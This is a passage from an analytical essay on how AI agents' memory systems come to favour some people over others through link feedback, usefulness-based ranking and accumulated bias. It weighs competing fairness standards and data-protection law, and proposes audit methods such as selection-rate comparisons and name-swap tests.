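The result depends on how strongly links affect retrieval. A more general rule gives A, who has *a* links, this chance against B, who has *b*:

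P(A) = *a*^β / (*a*^β + *b*^β)

With β = 1, this is Pólya's urn. With β = 2, someone with twice as many links is four times as likely to be retrieved. The table gives A's expected share of the links when A starts with two links against one. In the last column, the agent always retrieves whoever has more links.

| Retrievals so far | β = 1 | β = 1/2 | β = 2 | Always the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
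| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.6% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 83.3% |

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe the long-run outcomes. If β is below 1, everyone ends up with an equal share, whatever the start. If β is above 1, one person eventually gets every retrieval. The early leader is the most likely winner, but anyone could win. A small lead in a large record is very secure when β is above 1. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* considers two bins that already contain a great many balls. If one bin has 52% of them, its share will almost certainly never drop to 51%.

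Even with β = 1, shares stay stable on average only if people with equal numbers of links are equally likely to come up. If the agent slightly favours A for another reason, such as recognising A's name, Gottfried and Grosskinsky's results imply that A's share will approach 100%, though this can take a very long time. If A and B start with ten links each and A has a 10% advantage, A will have about 60% of the links after 1,600 retrievals and 74% after 1.35 million, though a private record may never be used that much.

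### Which rule do real records follow?

Most agents read only the first few search results, so retrieval is more like the last column of the table. If five pages fit and the porter's page always ranks sixth, it gains nothing, however close it was to fifth. The thresholds for creating pages and for full research have a similar effect.

A small boost can decide which people a search returns. Vectorize's *What Is GBrain?* explains that GBrain runs a search by meaning and a search by keyword, and each gives a page 1/(60 + rank) points. A page gets 0.0164 points from each search for ranking first and 0.0154 for ranking fifth. Pages that other pages link to then get a boost. If the boost multiplies the score, 7% is enough to lift a page that ranked fifth in both searches above one that ranked first in both. Newer versions of GBrain use another model to reorder the results. This changed the top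 result 60% of the time in Tan's benchmark, so links may have less influence on the final order.

Tan's published totals don't show how concentrated the links are. GBrain stores its pages in a version-controlled folder, so an owner could compare the links on two dates. If people who started with ten times as many links as others also gained ten times as many new ones, the record would resemble Pólya's urn. Their relative lead would be growing if they gained thirty times as many.

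### Memories that gain importance through use

Some systems raise a memory's rank when it seems to have helped with a task. The difficulty is deciding which memory helped. Suppose the director asks when the flats will reopen, and the agent retrieves the pages on the surveyor and the mayor. The answer comes entirely from the surveyor's page, but a common update rule gives both pages the same credit:

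new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With a reward of 1 and an α of 0.2, the mayor's and surveyor's pages both rise from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.68 after another success. The mayor's page gains value just by appearing alongside the surveyor's.

*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the memory-reward trap. It shows that the expected squared error in a memory's estimated value is *a*² + σ²/*n*, where *a* is bias and *n* is the number of times the memory has been retrieved. More retrievals reduce the error from chance, σ²/*n*, but not the bias, which can come from the other memories retrieved with it. When the agent was made to try neglected memories more often, feedback spread more widely, but performance fell because more irrelevant memories shared the credit.

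Their remedy keeps only four slots for each task, two for successes and two for failures, and replaces their contents over time. This raised the average score to 0.753, 2.9 percentage points above the best competing system. The tests covered computer and household tasks, so they don't show how the method would treat pages about people.

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, tried to give credit more selectively. After each answer, their program calculates what fraction of a retrieved memory's words appear in the answer, then updates the memory's importance:

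new importance = old importance + 0.3 × fraction of words used × 1/(rank + 1)

Importance can't exceed 1, and it never falls through disuse. Assuming the top result counts as rank 0, its importance rises by 0.15 each time half its words appear in the answer, so seven such uses would take it from 0 to the limit. Its similarity to the question then counts double in the ranking.

To stop popular memories from crowding out the rest, MEMOIR adds a bonus for memories that the agent has seldom retrieved:

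bonus = 0.05 × √(log(1 + questions so far) / (1 + times retrieved))

This bonus is small next to full importance. Suppose two memories each have a similarity of 0.5 to the 100th question, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one has full importance and 20 retrievals and the other has never been retrieved, the first scores about 1.02 and the second 0.61, leaving out the smaller parts of the formula. The unused memory would need a similarity of about 0.92 to match the first. But the limit on importance stops the gap from growing indefinitely, and a memory that reaches the limit late gets the same boost as one that reached it early.

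Anand and colleagues tested the system on 1,905 questions about ten long conversations. They measured recall, the share of the necessary memories that appeared among the top five results.

| Version | Change in recall, from 58.82% |
|---|---|
| Importance updates, no bonus | +0.42 points (not significant) |
| Updates and bonus | +1.13 |
| Same, updating only after confident answers | +1.50 |
| Same, using the correct answers as feedback | +1.84 |

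The third version, which is meant for real use, gained 7.17 points on questions that required combining several memories. The results suggest that the bonus helps, but Anand and colleagues didn't test the difference between the first two versions directly.

They also warn that biased, harmful or private memories could become easier to retrieve if they keep appearing in successful answers. This differs from the ordinary risk of storing such material because it "arises from the feedback loop itself". They recommend filtering content, letting users delete memories and auditing memories with high importance. Their experiments measured recall and did not test whether biased memories gained an advantage.

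Confidence is an imperfect safeguard because an agent that is confidently wrong will still strengthen the memories behind its mistake. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when an agent grades its own work, a stored grade acts as a reward once it affects which memories the agent selects, even though the underlying model never changes.

### Does bias build up in memory?

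Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, studied how bias develops over many conversations. They wrote 3,776 scenarios in nine domains: race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. In each one, a model gives someone a score from 0 to 100, such as a predicted salary percentile. The versions of a scenario give the person the same qualifications and change only their group.

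The researchers connected six models to three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta, and simulated 100 turns of conversation. The simulated user asked exam questions, and another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudice. For example, the user might mention an older colleague who couldn't cope with new software before asking an unrelated question. The memory system saved every exchange. Every 20 turns, the researchers gave each of the six models the scenarios and let it consult its memory but not add to it.

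The measure of bias is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave Germans an average of 71.8, Nigerians 69.9, Vietnamese people 68.1 and Iranians 66.6, a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The table shows how much the standard deviation, averaged over the nine domains, had grown by turn 80 when 30% of the messages were biased.

| Model and memory system | No remedy | With warning tags |
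|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | +2.43 | +1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | +0.23 | +0.12 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little. When the researchers introduced only one kind of prejudice, bias also rose in about 70% of the comparisons with other domains. Prejudice about age, however, often reduced other biases, perhaps because the messages expressing it made the model focus on efficiency.

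The remedy in the last column uses a separate model, which has no memory of the conversations, to label biased memories with a warning. According to the abstract, this happens when the system saves a memory, but according to the method section, it happens after retrieval. The remedy roughly halved the growth in bias when DeepSeek-V3.1 did the checking. When a small Llama model did the checking, it performed poorly, and DeepSeek's bias with Mem0 grew slightly more than with no remedy. A fixed instruction to be neutral helped less, partly because some models overcompensated.

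This study measures biased decisions that models make with the help of memory, not who gets an entry, a link or further research. It also doesn't show that bias reinforces itself, because biased messages kept arriving throughout, and by turn 80 the memory would have held about 24 of them. Researchers could test for this by stopping the biased messages after turn 20 and seeing whether the gaps kept growing.

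### What can shrink a lead

Lowering the weight of memories over time doesn't necessarily help people who start with low weights. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes systems that multiply a memory's similarity score by a weight that changes over time. If every weight falls by 10% a month, a person who starts with twice another's weight will always have twice as much. If weights fall only while a memory goes unused, they will fall for a former mayor whom nobody asks about, but also for a porter who comes up once a year. In the MEMOIR experiments, a version that reduced importance with age lowered recall by 0.28 points overall, but by 5.92 points on questions that needed several memories.

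When a newer fact replaces an older one, MEMOIR can archive the old memory by marking it inactive instead of deleting it, and the new memory starts with at least half the old one's importance. If Ruth Ames took over the inspection from Dev Malik, the note about Ames wouldn't start with no importance. In a preliminary test, this prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated facts.

Merging duplicates helps people whose records are split. Suppose the surveyor has six links, but her name is spelled two ways in the file, and each spelling has its own page with three links. Someone with four links will outrank both pages until they are merged. GBrain merges duplicate pages about people on a schedule.

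Merging can also lose information. In an audit of 100 merges made without safety checks, Anand and colleagues found that 18 had lost facts, compared with none of 100 that had passed the checks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeated rewriting can damage useful memories. If this applies to pages about people, the pages the agent updates most often could be at greatest risk.

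The most direct way to shrink a lead is to work on the thinnest pages first. This is negative feedback, which tends to even out shares, according to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018). GBrain's research tiers work in the opposite direction, because the instruction in Tessl's copy is to "scale effort to importance".

Filling in thin pages may still favour famous people. In one user's maintenance log, *Dream Cycle Summary* (2026), the agent expanded three thin pages while web search was unavailable. They covered universal basic income, the economist Yanis Varoufakis and the Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. A model can probably write about both men from what it learned in training, but it couldn't do the same for the porter. This single log doesn't establish a pattern. Improving thin pages also wouldn't help someone who has no page.

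## What would a fair judgment of importance look like?

Whether the mayor's lead over the night porter is unfair depends on who should be in the charity's file, and people disagree about that. A record could follow published coverage, match the general population, match the group of people eligible for it, serve its owner's purposes, or include as few people as possible. A record can meet one of these standards and fail another.

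Suppose an agent builds a record of public life in a city from newspaper articles. Women make up 28% of the entries, 30% of the people the articles mention and 50% of the city's population.

| Standard | What to compare the record with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published coverage | Women's 30% share of the people mentioned | Nearly meets it (ratio 0.93) |
| General population | Women's 50% share of the city | Fails (ratio 0.56) |
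| Eligible group | Women's share of that group | Unknown |
| Owner's purposes | The people the owner needs to find | Unknown |
| As few people as possible | The entries the owner could do without | Unknown |

### Following published coverage

The best argument for this standard is that other people can check it. An editor only has to find out what independent writers have published about a surgeon and a singer, not decide which of them matters more.

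The invented record does well here. If the agent gives entries to 250 of the 1,000 people the articles mention, 70 of the entries (28%) are about women. An even selection would have produced 75, and a shortfall of five could easily be chance. But mentions are only a rough measure, because Wikipedia's test requires coverage in some depth. If women were 25% of the people the articles covered in depth, 28% would be slightly more than their share.

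The main objection is that coverage itself favours men. Martini argues in *Notable enough?* that notability is not neutral, because it rests on public attention and on publicly recognised achievements such as awards, and men have had more of both. Most of the German Wikipedia's criteria for particular occupations cover work that men have historically done, such as architecture, soldiering and boxing. Activists have no criterion of their own, so editors argue about each one individually. About two-thirds of the 56 biographies of climate activists are about women, and editors nominated a third for deletion between 2018 and 2023.

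Martini's counts support only part of this argument. Women were about as likely as men to have a criterion that applied to them, and when editors explicitly cited a criterion, they deleted articles about women and men at about the same rate. But editors could apply a criterion evenly and still exclude more women if it rewards something fewer women have had the chance to do.

Many editors reply that an encyclopedia cannot repair gaps in its sources. In one German discussion, an editor pointed out that only 8 of the 88 entries on local politicians in the Swiss canton of Aargau were about women, and said Wikipedia had a responsibility not to reproduce inequality. Another answered that "we reproduce what's out there", however unfair it may be. Ripoll and colleagues make a similar point about Wikidata. If a country elects few women to the European Parliament, a record that lists few of them may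 have no gap, or none that its editors can close.

In the invented figures, women's share of the record is 22 points below their share of the population. The articles account for 20 of those points, and the agent's selection accounts for the other two. This reply is therefore a fair defence of the agent, but a weaker one of whoever chose the articles. Adding newsletters from schools, hospitals and tenants' associations might raise women's share of the articles above 30% before the agent judged anyone.

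### Matching a population

Matching the general population avoids relying on journalists' choices. On this view, if women are half of the city, half of a record of its public life should be about women, and any shortfall needs an explanation. Audits often use this standard because population figures are easy to find. Kronk compared Wikidata with the world's population, and Ghosh and colleagues did the same for GPTKB.

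Most records cover people whom earlier institutions had already selected. Ripoll and colleagues cite research that found women's share of Wikipedia's biographies is low for people born before the 19th century and has risen steadily for those born since. It forecast parity only for people born in 2034. In an encyclopedia that covers history, women would therefore make up less than half of the biographies even if its editors treated everyone evenly from now on.

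Reaching 50% women from the same articles would also require different thresholds for women and men. The agent would have to give entries to 125 of the 300 women (42%) and 125 of the 700 men (18%). Some owners might accept that as a correction for biased coverage. Others would say it gives a man less than half the chance of an entry that a woman with the same achievements has.

Comparing a record with the group of people eligible for it deals with some of these problems. A record of professors should resemble the people who hold professorships. If a group made up a smaller share of the record than of professorships, that would suggest a problem with the record rather than with universities. We can't tell from the invented figures whether the city's record meets this standard, because they don't include the number of women in its council, courts, companies or other parts of public life.

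Even with those figures, the result would depend on the definition of eligibility. Among the US biology professors discussed earlier, women held 36% of all posts but 30% of full professorships. If women had 28% of the entries in a record of that field, the disparity ratio would be 0.78 against all professors and 0.93 against full professors. The second ratio looks better because using full professors as the baseline assumes that universities' promotion decisions were fair. The strongest objection to the standard is that its result leaves out any prejudice in deciding who becomes eligible.

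### Serving the owner

Anyone may consult an encyclopedia, so the public has a reasonable interest in whom it covers. A private memory may have only one reader, who may properly care about very few people. If a retired teacher has an agent keep notes on a chess club and two grandchildren, and ten of the twelve people in the notes are male, nobody is worse off. Judging importance by what matters to the reader also works well for the charity's file, where it puts the surveyor ahead of the mayor.

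Judging importance by the owner's purposes can be circular, however. An owner can't ask for people they have never heard of, and an agent that infers the owner's purposes from past requests will tend to approve of whatever the record already contains. Independent evidence of what readers want can help. Ripoll and colleagues describe a study by Abián and others, which found that Wikidata's coverage gap between citizens of more and less developed countries was larger than users' information needs would suggest. Wikidata therefore fell short even when judged by how well it serves its users.

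The other weakness is that an owner's purposes may leave out the people the record affects. Suppose an engineering company has an agent build a shared memory from its meeting transcripts. A technician fixes a recurring fault in a pump, and the project leader presents the repair at a meeting. The agent creates a page for the project leader and mentions the repair there. When a manager later asks who solved the problem, or who could lead the next project, the agent names the project leader. The manager is satisfied, but the technician has lost credit and perhaps a promotion.

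Customers and suppliers can lose out in the same way if staff use the memory to decide whom to contact. A company's shared memory therefore needs a stricter standard than the teacher's notes. Employees are easy to identify from the staff list, so the company could give each of them a short entry about their work. No model would then have to decide who deserved an entry, but the agent would still decide what to add to each one, and the technician's could stay nearly empty.

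### Recording as few people as possible

The first three standards treat an entry as a benefit, but many people would rather not have one. The night porter could lose out either way. If the charity's agent leaves him out, he gets no credit for noticing the gas leak, and nobody thinks of asking him to speak to the residents. If the agent creates a page for him and researches him automatically, it might add a namesake's criminal conviction to the page, or infer from two late arrivals that he is unreliable. The director might read this before deciding his hours, and the porter would have no chance to correct it.

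For a private person, the automatically enriched page may well be worse than being left out. The mayor, however, chose public office and can answer criticism in public.

Accurate facts can do harm too. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPTKB version 1.5 listed a religion for 81,675 people, a sexual orientation for 4,594 and a disability for 1,273. They don't claim that this violates anyone's privacy, because the facts may come from public sources. But an agent that reads a company's email could record the same kinds of facts after an employee shared them with one colleague in confidence.

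An agent can often do its job with less information. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list, which would expose everyone else on it, or it could ask the organiser about that one person.

The percentages for the invented record don't show whether it meets this standard, because they don't include the number of entries or the amount of detail in each. And if an entry is a burden, a record that is 72% men puts more of that burden on men.

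The strongest objection to keeping fewer people is that the agent will probably drop those it already rates as unimportant. Stricter thresholds can also widen a gap, as the example of persons A and B showed. An owner could avoid this by limiting what the record contains about each person instead of how many people it includes. The porter's entry might give only his name, his job and his report of the leak, and the agent would do no web research on him unless a task required it.

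Privacy can also make it harder to check for fairness. An owner who never stored anyone's gender would have less sensitive information to protect, but couldn't easily find out that women had 28% of the entries.

### What data protection law requires

The main European law on such records is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United Kingdom has its own amended version. Both exempt what an individual does with personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity".

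The EU version comes with explanatory notes. One of them, which appears in gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, gives letters and address books as examples and rules out any connection to "a professional or commercial activity". The exemption also doesn't apply if the owner makes the data public, according to the Irish regulator's guidance in Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*

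The teacher's notes on the chess club would therefore be exempt. The charity's file would not, because the director keeps it for work, even though the charity is a nonprofit. An owner who mixed family birthdays with business contacts probably couldn't claim the exemption for the contacts. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that provide the means of keeping personal records, so a firm that stores the teacher's notes could still have duties under the GDPR.

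The closest precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-25/17* (2018), which concerned handwritten notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took about strangers while preaching door to door. The notes could include names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. Preachers kept them as a "memory aid" for later visits, without the strangers' knowledge or consent.

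The court decided that this was not a purely personal activity, because preaching extends beyond the preacher's private life. It also found that the religious community could be jointly responsible for the notes if it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it had no access to them. By the same reasoning, an employer that encourages its staff to keep agent memories about clients could be responsible for those memories even if it never opens them.

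The case arose under an older law with the same exemption. Because the notes were handwritten, the court also had to decide whether they were organised well enough to count as a filing system. That question wouldn't arise for an agent's memory, because the GDPR covers automated processing whether or not the data are in a filing system.

The AEPD advises organisations that use agents to store only what the agent needs and to avoid a "default memory" of unnecessary data. It also warns that agents may collect information about people who have nothing to do with the task. If an agent will make inferences or decisions about people, its memory should be current, consistent and of good quality, including with respect to bias. The AEPD also wants organisations to design agents from the start so that people can see, correct and erase what the memory contains about them.

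Under Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, a person can require an organisation to erase their data "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or the person may object and the organisation may have no overriding reason to keep it. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from the Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims and some archiving and research.

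Once the flats reopen, the surveyor could ask the charity to delete the agent's guesses about her motives. The charity could probably keep her findings if it needed them for a legal claim. An encyclopedia might be able to refuse to delete a biography on grounds of freedom of expression. A person can only ask for a page to be deleted if they know it exists. Deleting it may still leave mentions of them on other people's pages and in the agent's activity logs, which the AEPD says should be subject to the same rights.

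Data protection law does much less for someone a record leaves out, because that person has little or no data to correct or erase. The most relevant protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The AEPD explains that significant effects can include exclusion or discrimination. If the engineering company's agent alone chose whom to promote and passed over the technician, Article 22 might apply. If a manager used the agent's list but made a genuine decision, it probably wouldn't.

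Some of these rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed in October 2026 on their negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR. They want to keep the current definition of personal data, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the original proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. The technician might need to make a similar request to discover that the company's memory contains almost nothing about the repair.

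## How could these judgments be audited in an agent's memory?

No published audit appears to have measured which people get entries in an agent's memory by gender, region or status. The closest audits cover ChatGPT's memory, a list of short notes the chatbot saves about a user and can use in later conversations. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 notes from 766 people who donated their data. Of these, 703 (5.8%) contained identifying information about someone other than the user, such as a child's name and age or a spouse's employer. Garimella didn't classify these other people by gender or origin, or count the people whom users mentioned but ChatGPT left out of its notes.

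Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 notes and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. They examined what the notes contained about the user, as did *MemAudit* (2026), which compared several memory systems. Ma and colleagues measured biased decisions rather than memory entries.

The data for a direct audit may already exist. Dash and colleagues had both the notes and the conversations, which totaled 22,971 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Someone could list every person the users mentioned in those turns and check who ended up in a note. Research on news summaries, hiring and Wikidata offers suitable methods. Nobody seems to have applied them to entries in an agent's memory, so the worked examples here use invented numbers.

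### Why the finished pages aren't enough

Suppose an agent's memory has pages on 42 women and 60 men. If its sources mention 84 women and 120 men, the agent gave pages to half of each group. If they mention 200 of each, it gave pages to 21% of the women and 30% of the men. The pages are the same in both cases, so an auditor needs a list of everyone the sources mention to tell the cases apart.

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) showed how misleading a system's output can be when it isn't compared with its source. Steen and Markert had simple programs pick sentences from news articles in which 62% of the gendered words were male. They scored the programs for gender bias, with 0 meaning no bias, first against an equal split of male and female words and then against the split in the articles.

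| How the program picked sentences | Score against an equal split | Score against the articles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| The first three | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| More from sports articles, fewer from family ones | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Favouring men in sports articles and women in family ones | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The deliberately sexist program in the last row looked the fairest when measured against an equal split. Using the articles as the baseline corrected the first two programs' scores. But the third program, which ignored gender, still scored worse than the sexist one because sports articles mention more men. So even an auditor with the full candidate pool can find a gap that has nothing to do with how the agent responds to gender.

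Hermes comes with a maintenance routine that an owner can start by asking the agent to "audit" the record. The instructions from Nous Research list these checks:

| Check | What it finds | Why it misses a person without a page |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan pages | Pages that no other page links to | It examines only existing pages |
| Broken links | Links to pages that don't exist | The agent has no instruction to link to people it leaves out |
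| Stale content | Pages last updated more than 90 days before the newest source on the same subject | It starts from existing pages |
| Index and required fields | Pages missing from the index or lacking details such as a date | It examines only existing pages |
| Contradictions and weak evidence | Conflicting claims, low confidence, or a single source with no confidence rating | It examines only existing pages |
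| Changed sources | Source files that differ from the version the agent first saved | It compares files, not people |
| Housekeeping | Overlong pages, unapproved tags and an overlong log | It doesn't look for people |

The broken-link check comes closest, because it would list the 30 or so names that the agent for the Business Data Solutions wiki left as links to future pages. But it would not find the night porter in the charity's file, who has neither a page nor a link. The stale-content check already compares sources with pages, so with a small change it could start from the people in the sources and look for those without a page.

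The log would show if the agent deleted the porter's page, but not if it decided never to create one. The log's listed actions are ingest, update, query, lint (the maintenance routine), create, archive and delete.

An owner could add "reject" to the list. A useful entry would give the name as it appears in the source, the source itself, the number of mentions, the outcome (such as a line on someone else's page), the rule the agent applied, and the versions of the model and instructions. The agent could also use the log to recognise, at the porter's second mention, that he had been mentioned before.

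A rejection log still can't include anyone the agent failed to notice. To find those people, an auditor has to read a random sample of the sources and list everyone in them without looking at the agent's pages. Hermes makes this easier by keeping the original sources and a digital fingerprint of each, so the auditor can confirm that the text hasn't changed.

The log poses a privacy risk because it lists people whom the owner had little reason to record. Deleting it after each audit would reduce the risk. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion "auditable and reversible where possible", and an owner would have to balance that recommendation against keeping less information about the porter.

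### Comparing selection rates

With a candidate pool and a log, an auditor can count the women and men who pass each stage. Each rate in the table is a share of the people who passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources mention them | 200 | 200 | | | |
| Agent lists them as distinct people | 180 | 190 | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
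| They get an entry | 42 | 60 | 23% | 32% | 0.74 |
| Another page links to them | 36 | 54 | 86% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Agent researches them further | 12 | 27 | 33% | 50% | 0.67 |

Of the 200 women mentioned, 42 (21%) received an entry, compared with 60 of the 200 men (30%), a ratio of 0.70. The disparity ratio that Kronk used for Wikidata compares shares instead. Women are 50% of the candidates and 41% of the entries, so their disparity ratio is 0.82. An audit should state which ratio it reports, because the same record looks better on the disparity ratio.

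The difference between the two rates is 9 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval comes from:

difference ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. The result is 9 ± 8.5, or about 0.5 to 17.5 points, so the gap could be anything from trivial to very large. The last stage has the lowest ratio in the table but includes only 90 people. Its interval is about −4 to 37 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

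The formula also assumes that the agent decided on each person separately. But people in the same document are often recorded or left out together, as when LLMpedia's program lost whole batches of names because it couldn't read a reply. This usually makes the true interval wider, and the interval for entries would include zero if it were just 6% wider. Steen and Markert dealt with a similar problem by repeatedly drawing random sets of documents and recalculating the result each time. An auditor could do the same with meeting notes.

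Most private records are too small for this method. The charity's documents mention about 60 people. If 30 were women and 30 were men, the interval for the gap at the same rates would run from −13 to 31 points. An audit would need about 365 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap, so it would have to pool the records of many owners who use the same agent.

The next step is to compare people whom the sources mention equally often. The 400 people might divide like this:

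| Sources that mention the person | Women who get an entry | Men who get an entry |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 of 150 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Two or more | 27 of 50 (54%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Among people with similar numbers of mentions, women get entries as often as men or slightly more often. Women have fewer entries overall only because three-quarters of them appear in a single source. This is good evidence that the agent isn't reacting to gender when it creates entries.

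Adjusting for the number of mentions doesn't show that the record is fair, because the adjustment takes that number as given. If the minutes name men who speak but use "a resident said" for women, the women have fewer mentions, and the adjustment makes leaving them out look justified. The same happens if the agent counted the mentions and split some women's mentions between two spellings of a name, so the auditor should count them independently.

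Comparing women and men with equal numbers of mentions can also hide a higher standard for women. Suppose most of the women's mentions describe work they did, while many of the men's come from attendance lists. If both groups got entries at the same rate, the women would have had to do more to get one. An audit should therefore report both the raw gap and the adjusted gap.

### Changing only the name

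An auditor can test the agent's judgment more directly by giving it the same text twice with a different name. For example, the auditor could prepare 500 pairs of meeting notes. The two versions in each pair would be identical except that the person who reports a fault has a man's name and pronouns in version A and a woman's in version B.

| | Entry in version B | No entry in version B |
|---|---|---|
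| Entry in version A | 120 | 34 |
| No entry in version A | 18 | 328 |

In 448 pairs the agent made the same decision both times, so those pairs don't favour either version. If the name made no difference, the other 52 should divide about evenly, with 26 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(34 − 18)² / (34 + 18) = 256 / 52 = 4.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the man's name helped, but the effect is small. Version A led to an entry in 30.8% of the pairs and version B in 27.6%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 6.0.

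Some of the 34 women may have lost an entry by chance rather than because of their names, since an agent can give different answers to identical text. Two identical runs about ancient Babylon shared only a third of their names. The auditor should run version A twice to see how often the answers differ. If they differ in 45 of 500 pairs, most of the 52 disagreements between versions are probably random, and only the imbalance between 34 and 18 suggests an effect of the name. Running each version ten times would give a better estimate of how much the name changes the chance of an entry.

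Each run also has to start from the same copy of the memory. Otherwise, when the agent processes version B, it might find the page it created for version A and treat the second person as a duplicate. Ma and colleagues blocked saving during their tests, but that wouldn't work here because the auditor needs to see what the agent saves.

Replacing Colin Tranter with Farida Haque changes the apparent gender, ethnicity and perhaps religion at once, and many names also suggest a social class or generation. Changing Colin to Carol comes closer to isolating gender. To test origin, the auditor could collect many names from each country, ask people from those countries which class and age each name suggests, and then match names across countries on class and age.

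Fame is harder to rule out. Wang and Song excluded control names that belonged to anyone with a well-connected Wikidata entry, but Claude still claimed to recognise a specific person from 5% of the made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna from 15% and Gemini from 20%. An auditor should ask the model about each name beforehand and replace any it claims to recognise.

Mentioning other people in the text can also affect the judgment. When Wang and Song added that a job applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport, Luna's leadership rating rose by 0.19 points if the notes contained only hobbies, but fell by 0.25 if the notes were detailed. The two versions should therefore mention the same other people.

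Another option is to state the person's identity instead of giving a name. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested hiring decisions by adding phrases such as "Arab female software engineer" to otherwise identical résumés. This avoids accidental signals of fame, but it draws more attention to identity than ordinary meeting notes usually do.

An auditor who tests ten unrelated differences at the usual threshold has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Wang and Song reduced this risk by using 300 celebrities to form their predictions, then fixing the predictions and testing them on the other 695.

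### What published name swaps have found

Steen and Markert ran the closest published test to an audit of entries. They took 683 news articles and rewrote the first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in each were men and half were women, with 20 different assignments per article. Seven models summarised the results. The score compares the odds that a summary includes a person from each group:

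inclusion bias = (higher group's odds / lower group's odds) − 1

For gender, the seven scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.04. A score of 0.04 would raise a 50% chance of inclusion to about 51%. A similar test with names typical of Black and white Americans gave scores of 0.01 to 0.04 for six of the models. The seventh scored 0.17 and favoured Black-associated names.

The low scores don't seem to come from an insensitive test, because one model's score rose to 0.71 when Steen and Markert told it to focus on women. A score of 0.71 would turn a 50% chance into 63%.

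Steen and Markert did find that the summaries sometimes named people who weren't in the article. By their measure, about 81–94% of those whose gender they could identify were men. Many were historical figures from the time of the original articles, whose names the model had apparently memorized in training. An agent could therefore treat everyone in its sources equally and still add mostly men from outside them, so an audit should also count entries for people whom no source mentions.

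Mekky and colleagues later ran the test on eight other models, with one male and one female version of each article. The inclusion scores were 0.010 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.048 for Claude 4, 0.056 for GPT-4.1 and 0.088 for o4-mini. If the score works as in the original test, the highest would raise a 50% chance of inclusion to only about 52%. The results have no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

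These results are encouraging, but summarizing news may be an easy test. News stories usually put the main people first, so names have little influence on a model that selects people by their position in the text. Steen and Markert warn that bias might appear when the selection is harder, for example when a model must select from several documents, as an agent does when it builds its memory.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) tested thirteen models on collections of news, tweets and reviews, and found that most gave some groups too much space. The groups were defined by political ideology, stance, or positive or negative opinion, so the study doesn't show whether the same is true for gender or origin. But one of its measures, Coverage Parity, detects patterns across a whole body of summaries, and an audit of small private records would have to do the same.

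Models have shown clearer differences when judging people's merits. Wang and Song cite earlier name-swap audits that found systematic disparities by perceived race and gender in models' recommendations and hiring evaluations. Deciding who is "notable" involves both selecting from a text and rating a person, and only a test on memory entries would show which task it resembles more.

### Comparing models, instructions and owners

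Selection rates and name swaps can show that a gap exists, but not whether it comes from the model or the instructions. To find out, an auditor could give the same documents to three models, each with two sets of instructions, and run every combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs.

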